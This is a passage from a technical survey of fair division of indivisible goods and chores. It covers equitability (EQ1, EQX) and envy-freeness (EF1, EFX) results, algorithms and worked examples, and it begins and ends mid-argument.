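| d items held by agents 1 and 2 | Agent 3's value | Integer items that agents 1 and 2 need |
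|---|---|---|
| none | 3T | 2T and 2T |
| one, with agent 1 | 2T | 2T and T |
| one each | T | T and T |

Only the last row fits within 2T, and it requires an even split. The problem is therefore NP-complete even for three additive agents. The hardness is weak, because Hosseini and Sethia's dynamic program finds an EQ1 allocation, if one exists, in pseudo-polynomial time for any fixed number of agents.

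In both versions some agents value the grand bundle positively and others negatively.

### Values of 1, 0 and −1

When there are subjective items, Hosseini and Sethia's existence results require normalized valuations, meaning that all agents have the same total value for the full set of items. If every value is also 1 or −1, their polynomial-time algorithm always finds an EQ1 allocation that is EQX as well, for any number of agents.

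Their algorithm places the subjective items first and leaves the objective ones to the completion rule. For as long as it can, it gives a poorest agent a subjective item she likes, or a richest agent one she dislikes. The agents' values never differ by more than 1, so there are at most two levels at any moment, and we call the agents at these levels richer and poorer.

The algorithm gets stuck when every richer agent likes all the remaining items and every poorer agent dislikes them. It then tries to move one item that somebody already holds. Four kinds of move keep the values within 1 of each other:

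| From | To | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| a richer agent who likes the item | a richer agent who dislikes it | both fall |
| a richer agent who likes it | a poorer agent who likes it | they trade levels |
| a poorer agent who dislikes it | a richer agent who dislikes it | they trade levels |
| a poorer agent who dislikes it | a poorer agent who likes it | both rise |

After any of these moves, either an agent who likes the remaining items is at the lower level or an agent who dislikes them is at the upper level. That agent takes one of these items, and the algorithm continues.

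Sometimes no such move exists, and the argument then needs normalization. All the richer agents must like, and all the poorer agents must dislike, every unplaced item, every item that a richer agent holds and likes, and every item that a poorer agent holds and dislikes. These items favour the richer agents as strongly as possible. Since all totals are equal, the other items must make up the difference, so there must be at least as many of them. Rearranging this inequality shows that the sum of the richer agents' values plus the number of unplaced items is at most the sum of the poorer agents' values.

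If the poorer agents' common value is 0 or more, they must outnumber the richer agents. Each richer agent then gives a different poorer agent an item that the giver likes and the recipient dislikes, which lowers both agents' values by 1. At least one poorer agent receives no such item. She is now among the richest, so she can take one of the unplaced items. If the common value is negative, the same argument with the signs reversed shows that the richer agents outnumber the poorer ones, and the reversed transfers work.

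Hosseini and Sethia illustrate the algorithm with a six-agent instance. Only agent 1 likes the first five items, only agents 2 to 6 like the next five, and all the agents dislike the last two.

| Step | Value of agent 1 | Values of agents 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent takes an item she likes | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Agent 1 takes another | 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Stuck, so agent 1 hands one to agent 2 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
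| Agents 3, 4 and 5 take the other three items that agent 1 likes | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Agents 1 and 6 take the last two items | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When the algorithm is stuck, three items are unplaced, and 2 + 3 = 5 matches the poorer agents' combined value. The result is exactly equitable, but every agent would be better off if agent 1 kept her five favourites and did both chores. She would then have 3 and the others 1 each. That division has the highest possible minimum, but it is not EQ1. In an intermediate division, agents 2 and 3 each take one of agent 1's favourites and agent 1 does both chores. The values are then 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is EQ1.

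Hosseini and Sethia extend the EQ1 result to values of 1, 0 and −1, but they can no longer allocate the subjective items first. Suppose Bob values two items at 1 and Alice values them at −1. Two more items are worth 0 to Bob and 1 to Alice, and another two are worth −1 to Bob and 0 to Alice. Each agent's goods total 2 and chores total −2, but only the first two items are subjective, and no division of those two alone is EQ1. The extended algorithm therefore works with all the items at once, and it also moves items that one of the two agents involved values at 0.

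They left the question open for normalized valuations in general. With arbitrary values, the transfer that lets a stuck algorithm continue may be hard to find.

### Agreement on the sign is enough

Hosseini and colleagues answered that question in *The Landscape of Almost Equitable Allocations* (November 2025) with a more general theorem. If all agents' values for the grand bundle have the same sign, an EQ1 allocation exists for any number of agents with doubly monotone valuations, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds it. Doubly monotone valuations include all additive valuations, even with subjective items. Normalization, which makes the agents' total values equal, is a stronger condition than the theorem's sign condition.

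The algorithm needs only one property of the valuations, which the paper calls the marginal-witness property: if adding a set of items to a bundle does not lower its value, then some single item from the set could be added without lowering it. Additive valuations have this property because items with a non-negative sum cannot all be negative. Under doubly monotone valuations, items that each lower the value when added alone must all be chores, and adding more chores never raises the value, so adding the whole set lowers it too. Submodular valuations also have the property because, with diminishing returns, the joint effect of several items is at most the sum of their separate effects.

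Suppose all agents value the grand bundle at 0 or more. The algorithm starts with empty bundles and repeats these steps, where μ is the lowest value that any agent currently has.

1. If some agent would have μ or less after taking all the remaining items, give them all to her and stop.
2. If some agent would have μ or less after taking all the remaining items except one, give her all of them, including that one, and stop.
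3. Otherwise, give a poorest agent an item that does not lower her value.

Step 3 is always possible when it is reached. Because Step 1 did not apply, the poorest agent would gain from taking all the remaining items. By the marginal-witness property, she can therefore take at least one of them on its own without lowering her value.

Two invariants hold at the start of every round. Let μ′ be the lowest value in the previous round, or 0 in the first round.

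- **Invariant 1.** Every agent has at least μ′, and anyone with more would drop to μ′ or below if some one item left her bundle.
- **Invariant 2.** Every agent would have at least μ′ if she took all the remaining items.

Invariant 1 implies EQ1. If one agent has a higher value than another, removing some item from her bundle lowers her value to at most μ′, and the other agent's value is at least μ′.

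Both invariants survive an ordinary round. The poorest agent, who had μ, receives an item and would return to μ if she lost it. Everyone else has at least μ and could already drop to μ′, which is at most μ. For invariant 2, every agent would have more than μ with the remaining items, even without the one just placed, because step 2 did not apply. The agent who received that item would also have more than μ, because step 1 did not apply to her.

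The allocation is also EQ1 if the algorithm stops early, at step 1 or step 2. If it stops at step 1, the agent who takes everything ends with a value θ that is at least μ′, by invariant 2, and at most μ. Everybody else has at least θ and can drop to μ′ or below by losing one item, so the allocation is EQ1. If it stops at step 2, the agent ends above μ because step 1 did not apply, and losing the one excepted item takes her to μ or below. If the items run out, the allocation is EQ1 by invariant 1. With n agents and m items, there are at most m rounds, and each round compares about n bundles for every remaining item, so the algorithm needs on the order of nm² values.

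Take three agents with these valuations, which all add up to 10:

| | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| b | 3 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| c | −1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Only o3 is objective. One run goes as follows. The third and fourth columns give the numbers that steps 1 and 2 compare with μ:

| Round | Poorest agent and μ | Lowest value anyone would have with all remaining items | Lowest with all but one | Action | Values of a, b and c |
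|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, 0 | 10 | 5 | a takes o1 | 4, 0, 0 |
| 2 | b, 0 | 7 | 3 | b takes o3 | 4, 4, 0 |
| 3 | c, 0 | 7 | 3 | c takes o2 | 4, 4, 5 |
| 4 | a, 4 | 3 | | a takes o4, stop | 3, 4, 5 |

The final bundles are {o1, o4}, {o3} and {o2}. Agents b and c each hold a single item, so removing it closes the gap. But o4 went to a, the only agent who dislikes it. If b had received o4, the values would have been 4, 8 and 5, and if c had received it, they would have been 4, 4 and 9. Both alternatives are EQ1 and leave nobody worse off. Like the crossing algorithm for two agents, this algorithm stops at the first EQ1 allocation it can certify, even if that allocation is wasteful.

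A smaller example shows why step 2 is needed. Three agents all value one item at 5 and another at −4. Taking both would leave any agent with 1, which is above 0, so step 1 does not apply. If one agent took only the good, step 1 could then give the chore to another agent, resulting in values of 5, −4 and 0. That is not EQ1, because removing the good still leaves 0 against −4, and removing the chore leaves 0 against 5. Step 2 prevents this by giving both items to one agent, since she would have −4 if she took everything but the good. The final values are 1, 0 and 0.

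If all agents value the grand bundle at 0 or less, the algorithm can run on the negated valuations, because negation preserves both EQ1 and double monotonicity. Agreement on the sign of the grand bundle's value is sufficient for an EQ1 allocation to exist but not necessary, since one always exists when agents have objective valuations.

### Where agreement on the sign is not enough

For two agents, agreeing on the sign guarantees EQ1 under any valuations at all. With three agents it does not. Hosseini and colleagues give a counterexample in which the valuations are supermodular, meaning that an item adds at least as much to a larger bundle as to any smaller bundle inside it. There are five interchangeable items, and only the number of items matters:

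| Number of items | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

All three agents value the grand bundle at 5, yet no allocation is EQ1:

- **Agent 1 or 2 has nothing.** Say it is agent 1. Agent 3 can then hold at most one item, since with two she would still have 1 after losing one. Agent 2 holds at least four and still has at least 1 after losing one.
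- **All three have something.** Agents 1 and 2 hold at most four items between them, so one of them has two or fewer and a negative value. Agent 3 has at least 1, and losing an item leaves her with at least 0. If the poorer agent loses an item instead, she ends at −3 or 0, still behind.
- **Only agent 3 has nothing.** If agents 1 and 2 hold two and three items, their values are −1 and 1. The agent with −1 is behind agent 3, and losing an item takes her down to −3. If they hold one and four, their values are −3 and 3. Removing an item from the larger bundle leaves 1 against −3, and removing the only item from the smaller one leaves 0 against 3.

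The marginal-witness property fails here at the first step. Three items together are worth 1 to agent 1, but each alone is worth −3, so she cannot build a good bundle one item at a time without passing through worse ones.

The same construction proves that deciding whether an EQ1 allocation exists is NP-complete. It starts from a list of integers, each less than a quarter of the total. Agents 1 and 2 value any non-empty bundle at twice its sum minus the total, and agent 3 counts items. If the list splits evenly, agents 1 and 2 can take half each, leaving agent 3 with nothing, and all three have value 0. The paper shows that any EQ1 allocation must divide the items this way. The quarter condition does not make Partition easier, because adding four copies of the total to any list produces a list that meets it.

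Negating every value turns supermodular valuations into submodular ones, so the results for the two signs mirror each other:

| Valuations, three or more agents | All value the grand bundle at 0 or more | All value it at 0 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Additive or doubly monotone | EQ1 exists | EQ1 exists |
| Submodular | EQ1 exists | may not exist |
| Supermodular | may not exist | EQ1 exists |

### Adding envy-freeness

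When all items are goods, two agents with equal totals always have an allocation that is both EQ1 and EF1. In an August 2026 paper, Hosseini and colleagues show that such an allocation may not exist for three or more agents. Suppose three agents divide six goods. Agents 1 and 2 value the first good at 115 and the others at 1 each, and agent 3 values every good at 20, so all three totals are 120. Agents 1 and 2 cannot both have the first good, so one of them has a bundle she values at 5 or less. EQ1 then limits agent 3 to one good, because with two she would still have 20 after losing one. Agents 1 and 2 share at least five goods, so one of them holds three or more. Agent 3 values that bundle at 40 or more even without one good, but her own at no more than 20, which violates EF1.

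Agents 1 and 2 are identical, and the two notions coincide for identical agents, so one agent with different values is enough to make the notions incompatible. If every value is 0 or 1 and all agents have the same total value, the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for up to seven agents and a counterexample with 113 agents and 341 goods. The question is open for eight to 112 agents.

### EQX when the number of agents can grow

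Two agents who disagree may have no EQX allocation, and deciding whether they do is weakly NP-hard. Barman and colleagues prove that the problem is strongly NP-hard when the number of agents is part of the input. Their reduction is from 3-Partition in its standard form, with 3r integers to be split into r triples of sum B. The instance has r + 1 agents, an item for each integer and two more items, y and z. L is a number much larger than rB:

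| | Each integer item | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 to r | the integer | L | −L |
| Agent r + 1 | −10L | B | 1 |

If the integers split as required, agents 1 to r can take one triple each, worth B, and agent r + 1 can take y and z, worth B + 1. Removing z, her smaller good, leaves her with B, so the allocation is EQX. For the converse, the proof shows step by step that every EQX allocation looks like this:

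1. **Agent r + 1 holds no integer item.** If she held two, she would still be near −10L after losing one, while nobody else can fall below −L. If she held just one, some other agent would hold at least two, and after losing one of them that agent would still have at least −L, far more than agent r + 1.
2. **She holds z.** Suppose another agent holds it. If that agent does not also hold y, her value is negative, and whoever holds y would have at least 0 after losing it. If she holds both, agent r + 1 has nothing, and some agent has at least two integer items and a positive value after losing one.
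3. **She holds y.** Otherwise her value is 1, and the r other agents share 3r + 1 goods worth at least 1 each. One of them holds four or more and has at least 3 after losing one.

Agent r + 1 therefore values its bundle at B + 1, or at B without z. EQX requires every other agent to value its own bundle at B or more. Those r bundles are worth rB in total to their owners, so each is worth exactly B.

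If the integers are small, all the numbers in the instance are small too, so the hardness is strong. An EQ1 allocation is easy to find in these instances, even though agent r + 1 values the grand bundle negatively and the others value it positively. Agent r + 1 can take y and z, and the integer items can go one at a time to whichever of the other agents currently values her own bundle least.

### EQX when agents agree about the items

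With objective additive valuations, nobody has found three or more agents without an EQX allocation, and nobody has proved that there are none. The two-way greedy algorithm, which settles the case of two agents, can fail with three:

| | g | c1 | c2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Agent 3 | 100 | −3 | −4 |

All agents start at value 0. If ties are broken so that agent 1 counts as the poorest and agent 2 as the richest, the algorithm compares agent 1's value of 1 for g with agent 2's value of −3 for c1 and gives c1 to agent 2, who becomes the poorest. If the next tie is broken so that agent 3 counts as the richest, she takes c2 and falls to −4. She is now the poorest, so she takes g. The final values are 0, −3 and 96. Removing c1 from agent 2's bundle raises her value only to 0, still below agent 3's 96, so the allocation is not EQX.

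The algorithm works for two agents because it gives a chore to one agent only if the chore is at least as large as every remaining good is to the other. Here c1 was larger than g was to agent 1, but agent 3 later took g, which is worth 100 to her. An EQX allocation still exists, in which agent 3 takes all three items for a total value of 93.

Barman and colleagues prove that EQX allocations exist in two special cases. In the first, all agents assign the same value to each chore, though they may differ about the goods. The proof picks a best allocation in the leximin++ order, which Plaut and Roughgarden introduced for EFX. This order compares allocations by their lowest value, then by the number of items held by the agent with that value, then by the next-lowest value, and so on. If a good violates EQX, moving it to the poorer agent improves the allocation in this order, because its former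 owner still has more than the poorer agent had. If a chore violates EQX, moving it from the poorer agent to the richer one also improves the allocation. The richer agent had more than the poorer agent would have had without the chore. Since both assign the chore the same value, the richer agent still has more after taking it than the poorer agent had before. A best allocation is therefore EQX.

That last step fails if the agents dislike a chore to different degrees. Suppose one agent values three items at 5, 10 and −1, and another values them at 0, 10 and −100. The best allocation in the leximin++ order gives the first agent the first and third items, so her value is 4 and the second agent's is 10. This allocation is not EQX, because removing the chore raises the first agent's value only to 5. Moving the chore to the second agent would reduce that agent's value from 10 to −90.

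The second special case has a single chore, which agents may value differently. Barman and colleagues start by giving everything to agent 1, then move goods that violate EQX to the poorest agent until no good violates it. If the chore still violates EQX, they move it to the richest agent and go back to moving goods. Moving the chore can lower the allocation in the leximin++ order, so the proof also tracks the value that the chore's holder would have without it. This value rises each time the chore moves, because the new holder was already richer than the old one would have been without the chore.

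The lowest value also never falls while only goods are moving. When an agent receives the chore, she has no good whose removal would leave her above the lowest value, so she cannot lose a good until she has gained one. She gains one only when her value is the lowest, and the lowest value never falls after that. The process therefore ends, though the proof gives no polynomial bound on its running time. Both results also hold with goods and chores exchanged, so an EQX allocation exists when all agents value each good identically or when there is only one good.

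In the January 2026 journal version of their paper, Barman and colleagues still list the general case as open and consider it challenging to find efficient algorithms even for the two special cases. Hosseini and colleagues mention no solution to the general case in the survey of equitability results in their August 2026 paper.

### Valuations that are never negative

The November 2025 paper also covers agents for whom adding an item can lower a bundle's value, but never below 0, as when a third desk leaves the flatmates no room to walk. Bilò, Loebl and Vinci (2026), in *Approximately Envy-free and Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Items for Non-monotone Valuations*, had guaranteed a weaker form of EQ1 for such agents, in which closing a gap may require removing one item from each of the two bundles. They left open whether an EQ1 allocation always exists, and Hosseini and colleagues proved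 that it does.

The method for n agents hands out items in sets. At each step, it considers every pairing of an agent with a non-empty set whose removal would leave at least n − 1 items. It picks the pairing with the lowest resulting value and gives that agent the set. When exactly n − 1 items remain, each agent except the last to receive a set takes one.

Because the method always chooses the option with the lowest value, whoever receives a set then has the highest value or ties for it. Any lower option would have been chosen earlier. Let θ be the value of the last agent to receive a set. Before the final items are allocated, every agent has θ or less. Any other agent with any one of the final items would have θ or more, since otherwise the method would have picked that option instead. Each of these agents therefore ends with θ or more and would have θ or less without her last item, which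 gives EQ1. If there are at least as many items as agents, every agent receives at least one.

The theorem can be used to split the nodes of a network into k non-empty parts, each with about the same number of links to the rest. Each part goes to one of k identical agents, who value a set of nodes by the number of links that leave it. The theorem then guarantees that the numbers of links leaving any two parts differ by at most Δ, the largest number of links at any node. The earlier bound, by Siddharth Barman and Paritosh Verma, was 5Δ + 1.

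The method takes exponential time because it searches through all sets of items. For valuations that are non-negative and submodular, such as the link counts, a version of the marginal-witness algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time. It is open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for all non-negative valuations.

The paper also leaves open the case of subadditive valuations, under which two separate bundles are never worth more together than the sum of their values. Hosseini and colleagues prove that an EQ1 allocation always exists for identical agents who value the grand bundle at 0 or more. They give one agent the largest set L with negative value. Adding any non-empty set S of the remaining items to L brings the total value to at least 0, because L is the largest set with negative value. By subadditivity, S is then worth more than 0 by itself, so the method for non-negative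 valuations applies from then on. When the agents' valuations differ, a set worth more than 0 to the agent holding L may be worth less than 0 to the others, and it is unknown whether an EQ1 allocation always exists.

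## Envy-freeness for three or more agents

When some agents value the grand bundle positively and others negatively, deciding whether an EQ1 allocation exists is NP-complete, even for three agents. But any number of agents with additive valuations have an EF1 allocation, even if they disagree about which items are goods, and they can find one by taking turns in the right order. An EFX allocation, however, may not exist for four agents, even when every item is a chore for all of them.

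### Taking turns twice

In round-robin, the agents take turns in a fixed order, and each picks her favourite remaining item. The result is EF1 if all items are goods or all are chores, but Aziz and colleagues show that it can fail when there are both. Suppose Alice and Bob both value one item at 2 and three others at −3. Alice picks the good, Bob takes a chore, Alice takes a chore, and Bob takes the last one. Bob would still envy Alice if one of his chores were removed (−3 against −1) or if the good were removed from her bundle (−6 against −3).

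Alice gains from the order twice, because she has the first pick of the goods and Bob has to take the chore left over at the end. The double round-robin algorithm of Aziz and colleagues separates the two kinds of item and reverses the order in between:

1. Put the items that nobody values above 0 in one group and the items that at least one agent likes in another.
2. Add dummy items, worth 0 to everyone, to the unwanted group until its size is a multiple of the number of agents, n.
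3. Let the agents pick from the unwanted group in the order 1, 2, …, n, again and again, until it is empty.
4. Let them pick from the wanted group in the order n, …, 2, 1, again and again. An agent who likes none of the remaining items passes.
5. Discard the dummies.

All subjective items are in the wanted group, and because agents may pass, nobody has to take one she dislikes.

If Alice goes first, the algorithm gives her the dummy and one chore and gives Bob two chores. Bob then picks the good. Alice's value is −3 and Bob's is −4. Without one of his chores, Bob's value would be −1.

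The dummies give every agent the same number of turns picking from the unwanted group. Suppose two agents divide one good worth 5 and one chore worth −5. Without a dummy, agent 1 would take the chore and agent 2 the good, and agent 1 would envy agent 2 unless both items were removed. With a dummy, agent 1 takes the dummy and agent 2 takes both real items.

The next instance has three agents and eight items. Nobody wants c1 to c4, everybody wants p and q, and the agents disagree about r and s:

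| | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −5 | 8 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | −2 | −2 | −3 | −6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Agent 3 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −6 | 6 | 4 | −3 | 5 |

The unwanted group needs two dummies to reach six items.

| Round | Order | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted items, round 1 | 1, 2, 3 | dummy | dummy | c1 | 0, 0, −1 |
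| Unwanted items, round 2 | 1, 2, 3 | c2 | c3 | c4 | −2, −3, −7 |
| Wanted items, round 1 | 3, 2, 1 | s | q | p | 0, 2, −1 |
| Wanted items, round 2 | 3, 2, 1 | | r | passes | 0, 5, −1 |

Agent 1 values her own bundle at 0 and agent 3's at 2, but she would value agent 3's at −6 if p were removed from it. Agent 3 values her own bundle at −1 and agent 1's at 2, but she would value her own at 5 if c4 were removed from it. No agent envies any other bundle, so the allocation is EF1.

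### Why one removal is enough

Take any two agents i and j, where i comes earlier in the order 1, 2, …, n.

**Unwanted items.** Agent i picks before j in every round, so she values each of her picks at least as highly as j's pick in the same round. She therefore does not envy j over these items. Agent j may envy i, but removing j's last pick eliminates that envy. Each of j's other picks came before i's pick in the following round, so j values it at least as highly as that pick. This leaves only i's first pick, which is worth at most 0 to j.

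For the wanted items, j picks before i in every round, so j does not envy i over them. Agent i may envy j, but removing j's first pick eliminates this envy. Before each of j's later picks, i had a turn at which she either took an item she liked at least as much or passed because she liked none of the remaining items.

Each agent can therefore envy the other over only one of the two groups. With additive valuations, we can add an agent's values for the two groups, so removing one item is enough to end either agent's envy of the other. The algorithm takes on the order of m² log m or mn steps, whichever is larger, for m items and n agents.

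### Trading bundles along a cycle of envy

In the example, agents 1 and 3 envy each other. If they swapped bundles, their values would rise from 0 and −1 to 2 each. Richard Lipton and colleagues used such swaps in a method for allocating goods, which works whenever adding an item never lowers a bundle's value. The method gives each new good to an agent whom nobody envies. If everyone is envied, some agents form a cycle in which each envies the next, and each agent in the cycle takes the next one's bundle.

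With goods, these swaps cannot break EF1. Nobody ends up with a bundle she likes less than her old one, and the good whose removal ends the envy moves with the envied bundle.

The obvious version for chores gives each new chore to an agent who envies nobody, and swaps bundles along a cycle if there is no such agent. Aziz and colleagues had claimed that an adaptation of this kind works, but Bhaskar and colleagues found a counterexample with additive valuations:

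| | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 | c6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | −1 | −4 | −2 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent 2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Agent 3 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −10 |

After six steps agent 1 holds c1 and c4, agent 2 holds c2 and c5, and agent 3 holds c3 and c6. The allocation is EF1, but everyone envies someone:

| | Value of {c1, c4} | Value of {c2, c5} | Value of {c3, c6} |
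|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | −4 (her own) | −4 | −3 |
| Agent 2 | −4 | −4 (her own) | −3 |
| Agent 3 | −2 | −6 | −11 (her own) |

If there is a seventh chore, a swap has to come before it is assigned. Agents 2 and 3 envy each other, so they could trade. Agent 3 would then hold c2 and c5, which she values at −6 in total, and would still envy agent 1, whose bundle she values at −2. Removing either of her chores would raise her value only to −3, so the allocation would no longer be EF1. Before the trade, agent 3 was worse off, but removing c6 would have ended her envy. With chores, the item whose removal ends the envy is in the envious agent's own bundle, and she gives it up when she trades.

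Bhaskar and colleagues solve this by choosing a cycle in which each agent points to the bundle she likes best. If everyone envies someone, such a cycle must exist, and each agent in it receives her favourite bundle and so envies nobody. Agents outside the cycle keep their bundles, and the other bundles only change owners. In the example, agents 1 and 2 point to agent 3's bundle and agent 3 points to agent 1's, so agents 1 and 3 trade. Their values become −3 and −2, and the allocation stays EF1.

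The full algorithm covers all doubly monotone valuations. It first allocates the items that at least one agent considers a good. Each goes to an agent who considers it a good and whom no other such agent envies, and the algorithm may then swap bundles along any envy cycle. Agents who consider the item a chore don't envy the recipient any more than before. The algorithm then allocates the items that everyone considers chores, swapping bundles only along cycles in which each agent receives their favourite bundle.

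### When an item can change from a good to a chore

Doubly monotone valuations cannot describe someone who likes the first hour of housework but dislikes the third. For two agents, cutting a line of items gives an EF1 allocation under any valuations. For three or more, Shah and Verma list the question of whether an EF1 allocation always exists as open in August 2026, both in general and for valuations that are never negative. Bhaskar, Kumar and Rakshitha (2024), in *EF1 Allocations for Identical Trilean and Separable Single-Peaked Valuations*, describe it as open even for three identical agents. EF1 and EQ1 are equivalent for identical agents, so the 2025 theorem on EQ1 has since settled the part of that case where valuations are never negative. The cases still open for identical agents all involve bundles with negative value.

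There are several partial results:

| Valuations | Number of agents | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean: every bundle has one of two values | any | EF1 |
| Identical, and every bundle is worth 0, a or b | any | EF1 |
| Separable single-peaked, with the same peaks for all agents | any | EF1 |
| Separable single-peaked, with different peaks | three | EF1 |
| Never negative, or never positive | any | envy ends after removing at most one item from each of the two bundles |

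Under Boolean valuations, each agent is either satisfied with a bundle or not, and adding an item can satisfy an agent or stop them being satisfied. Shah and Verma prove that an EF1 allocation exists by separating the agents who are satisfied with the empty bundle from those who are not.

Suppose first that no agent is satisfied with an empty bundle. Choose an allocation that satisfies as many agents as possible and, among those, one in which the satisfied agents hold the fewest items in total. If an unsatisfied agent a envies agent j, then removing any item e from j's bundle ends the envy. If the envy remained after removing some e, a could take j's bundle without e and be satisfied, while j took e together with a's old bundle. Then either the number of satisfied agents would rise, or j would become unsatisfied and the satisfied agents would hold one item fewer in total. Both contradict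 the choice of allocation.

If only some agents are satisfied with nothing, they get nothing, and the others divide all the items in the same way.

If every agent would be satisfied with no items, an algorithm by Bhaskar, Kumar and Rakshitha applies. It repeats the following step while every remaining agent would be unsatisfied with all the remaining items. Starting with the set of all remaining items, it sets items aside one at a time for as long as every remaining agent would still be unsatisfied with the set. When it can set aside no more, some agent would be satisfied if the set lost one more item, and she receives the set. The agents still waiting don't envy her, and removing one item would end any envy of her own. Once a remaining agent would be satisfied with everything left, she takes it and the other remaining agents get nothing. If only one agent remains, she takes whatever is left.

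Suppose three agents divide four identical shifts. Agent 1 is satisfied with zero or two shifts, agent 2 with zero or one, and agent 3 only with zero. None of them would be satisfied with three or four shifts, but agent 1 would be satisfied with two, so she receives three. Agent 2 receives the remaining shift and agent 3 receives none. Only agent 1 is unsatisfied, and removing one of her shifts would satisfy her.

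Bhaskar, Kumar and Rakshitha extend EF1 to identical agents who assign each bundle one of three values, which can be interpreted as approval, disapproval or no opinion.

**Single-peaked valuations.** In their other class, the items come in types. An agent's value for a type rises with the number of items of that type she receives, up to a peak, and then falls. Her total value is the sum of her values for each type.

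In both classes, there may be no EFX allocation. Suppose two flatmates must take in three dogs, and each values one dog at 1 and two or three dogs at −1. If one flatmate takes all three, they envy the other even after a dog is removed, because two dogs are still worse than none. If one takes two and the other takes one, their values are −1 and 1. Removing one of the two dogs ends the envy, so the split is EF1. It is not EFX, because removing the other flatmate's only dog leaves them with none, which is still better than two.

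**One item from each bundle.** Bilò and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee in the last row of the table, that removing at most one item from each of two agents' bundles ends any envy between them. Suppose an agent values her own bundle at 1 and another's at 3, and removing one item from either bundle can at best change its value to 2. She is still envious after either removal alone, but not after both. The proof uses Sperner's lemma, a result about colouring the vertices of a subdivided triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The guarantee holds even if the items lie in a line and every agent must receive an unbroken stretch.

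### EFX with goods and chores together

EFX can fail for mixed items even with additive valuations, and the agents do not have to disagree about which items are goods. Suppose four agents divide one good, g, and six chores:

| | b1, b2, b3 | g | c1, c2, c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | −7 each | 4 | −1 each |
| Agents 3 and 4 | −1 each | 4 | −7 each |

Swapping the b chores with the c chores turns one pair of agents into the other, so we can assume that agent 1 holds g. There are four cases:

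- **Agent 1 holds no chores.** Her bundle is worth 4 to everyone. Anyone with a chore would still envy her after removing it, so the other agents must hold nothing. But then nobody holds the chores.
- **She holds some c chores but no b chores.** Her bundle is worth at least 1 to agent 2, so by the same reasoning agent 2 holds nothing. Agents 3 and 4 share the three b chores, so one of them has at least two chores. After removing one, she still envies agent 2.
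- **She holds some b chores but no c chores.** Her bundle is worth at least 1 to agents 3 and 4, so they hold nothing. Agent 2 has all three c chores and envies them even after removing one.
- **She holds both kinds.** Removing a c chore leaves her with at most 4 − 7 = −3. Any other agent without a b chore has at most two c chores, worth −2 or more to agent 1. To avoid this envy, all three of the others would need a b chore, but agent 1 has at least one and there are only three.

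No allocation is EFX. The same argument works for lexicographic preferences if agents 1 and 2 rank the b chores first, then g, then the c chores, and agents 3 and 4 do the reverse.

The good allows its holder to accept the three chores she minds less, but the other three chores have no good to offset them. A second good worth 4 to everyone solves the problem. Agent 1 can take one good and all the c chores, and agent 3 can take the other good and all the b chores. Each then values her own bundle at 1, while agents 2 and 4 have nothing. Agent 2 envies agent 1, but without the good, agent 1's bundle would be worth −3 to agent 2, and the envy would disappear. The same holds for agent 4's envy of agent 3.

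*Fairly Allocating Goods and (Terrible) Chores* uses a similar idea to prove that deciding whether an EFX allocation exists is NP-complete for lexicographic preferences over mixed items. The reduction is from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the problem of deciding whether some sets from a given list of three-element sets cover every element exactly once. Each element becomes a group of chores, and each set becomes a pair of agents who care more about getting a good than about avoiding the chores of that set's elements. Giving out the goods corresponds to choosing sets. The reduction uses only objective valuations, so the problem is hard even without subjective items.

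The paper also shows that an EFX allocation always exists, and can be found in polynomial time, when agents have lexicographic preferences and each ranks either all her chores above all her goods or all her goods above all her chores. The seven-item instance does not meet this condition because every agent ranks g between two groups of chores.

### EFX for chores alone

In June 2026, *EFX for Additive Chores* showed that even the good is unnecessary. For every number of agents from four up, there is an instance with only chores and additive valuations that has no EFX allocation. The instance for four agents has 13 chores in three groups, with these costs:

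| | Three large chores | Five b chores | Five c chores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 20 each | 1 each | 7 each | 100 |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 20 each | 7 each | 1 each | 100 |

In an EFX allocation, if an agent removes her least burdensome chore, she finds her remaining bundle no more burdensome than any other agent's bundle.

**Nobody holds two large chores.** An agent with all three would have a cost of at least 40 after one chore was removed. The other three bundles would cost her at most 40 in total, so one of them would cost less than 14. An agent with exactly two would have a cost of at least 20 after a removal. The other three bundles would cost her at most 60 in total, so each would have to cost exactly 20. One of them would then be the remaining large chore alone. She could not hold any of the five chores that cost her 7, because her cost after a removal would then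 exceed 20. The other two bundles would therefore contain all five, so one would contain at least three and cost her at least 21.

Three agents therefore hold one large chore each. By symmetry, we can assume that agent 1 holds none.

**Agent 1's bundle costs every agent at least 20.** Suppose it cost another agent, i, less than 20. Then i could hold only her large chore, because if she also held a smaller one, she would still have a cost of at least 20 after removing it and would envy agent 1. Each of the other two agents with a large chore could hold at most one smaller chore, or she would envy i after a removal. Agent 1 would then hold at least eight of the ten smaller chores, which cost her at least 26, or 25 after a removal. She would envy i, whose bundle costs her only 20. The claim also holds for agent 1 herself, because her costs are the same as agent 2's.

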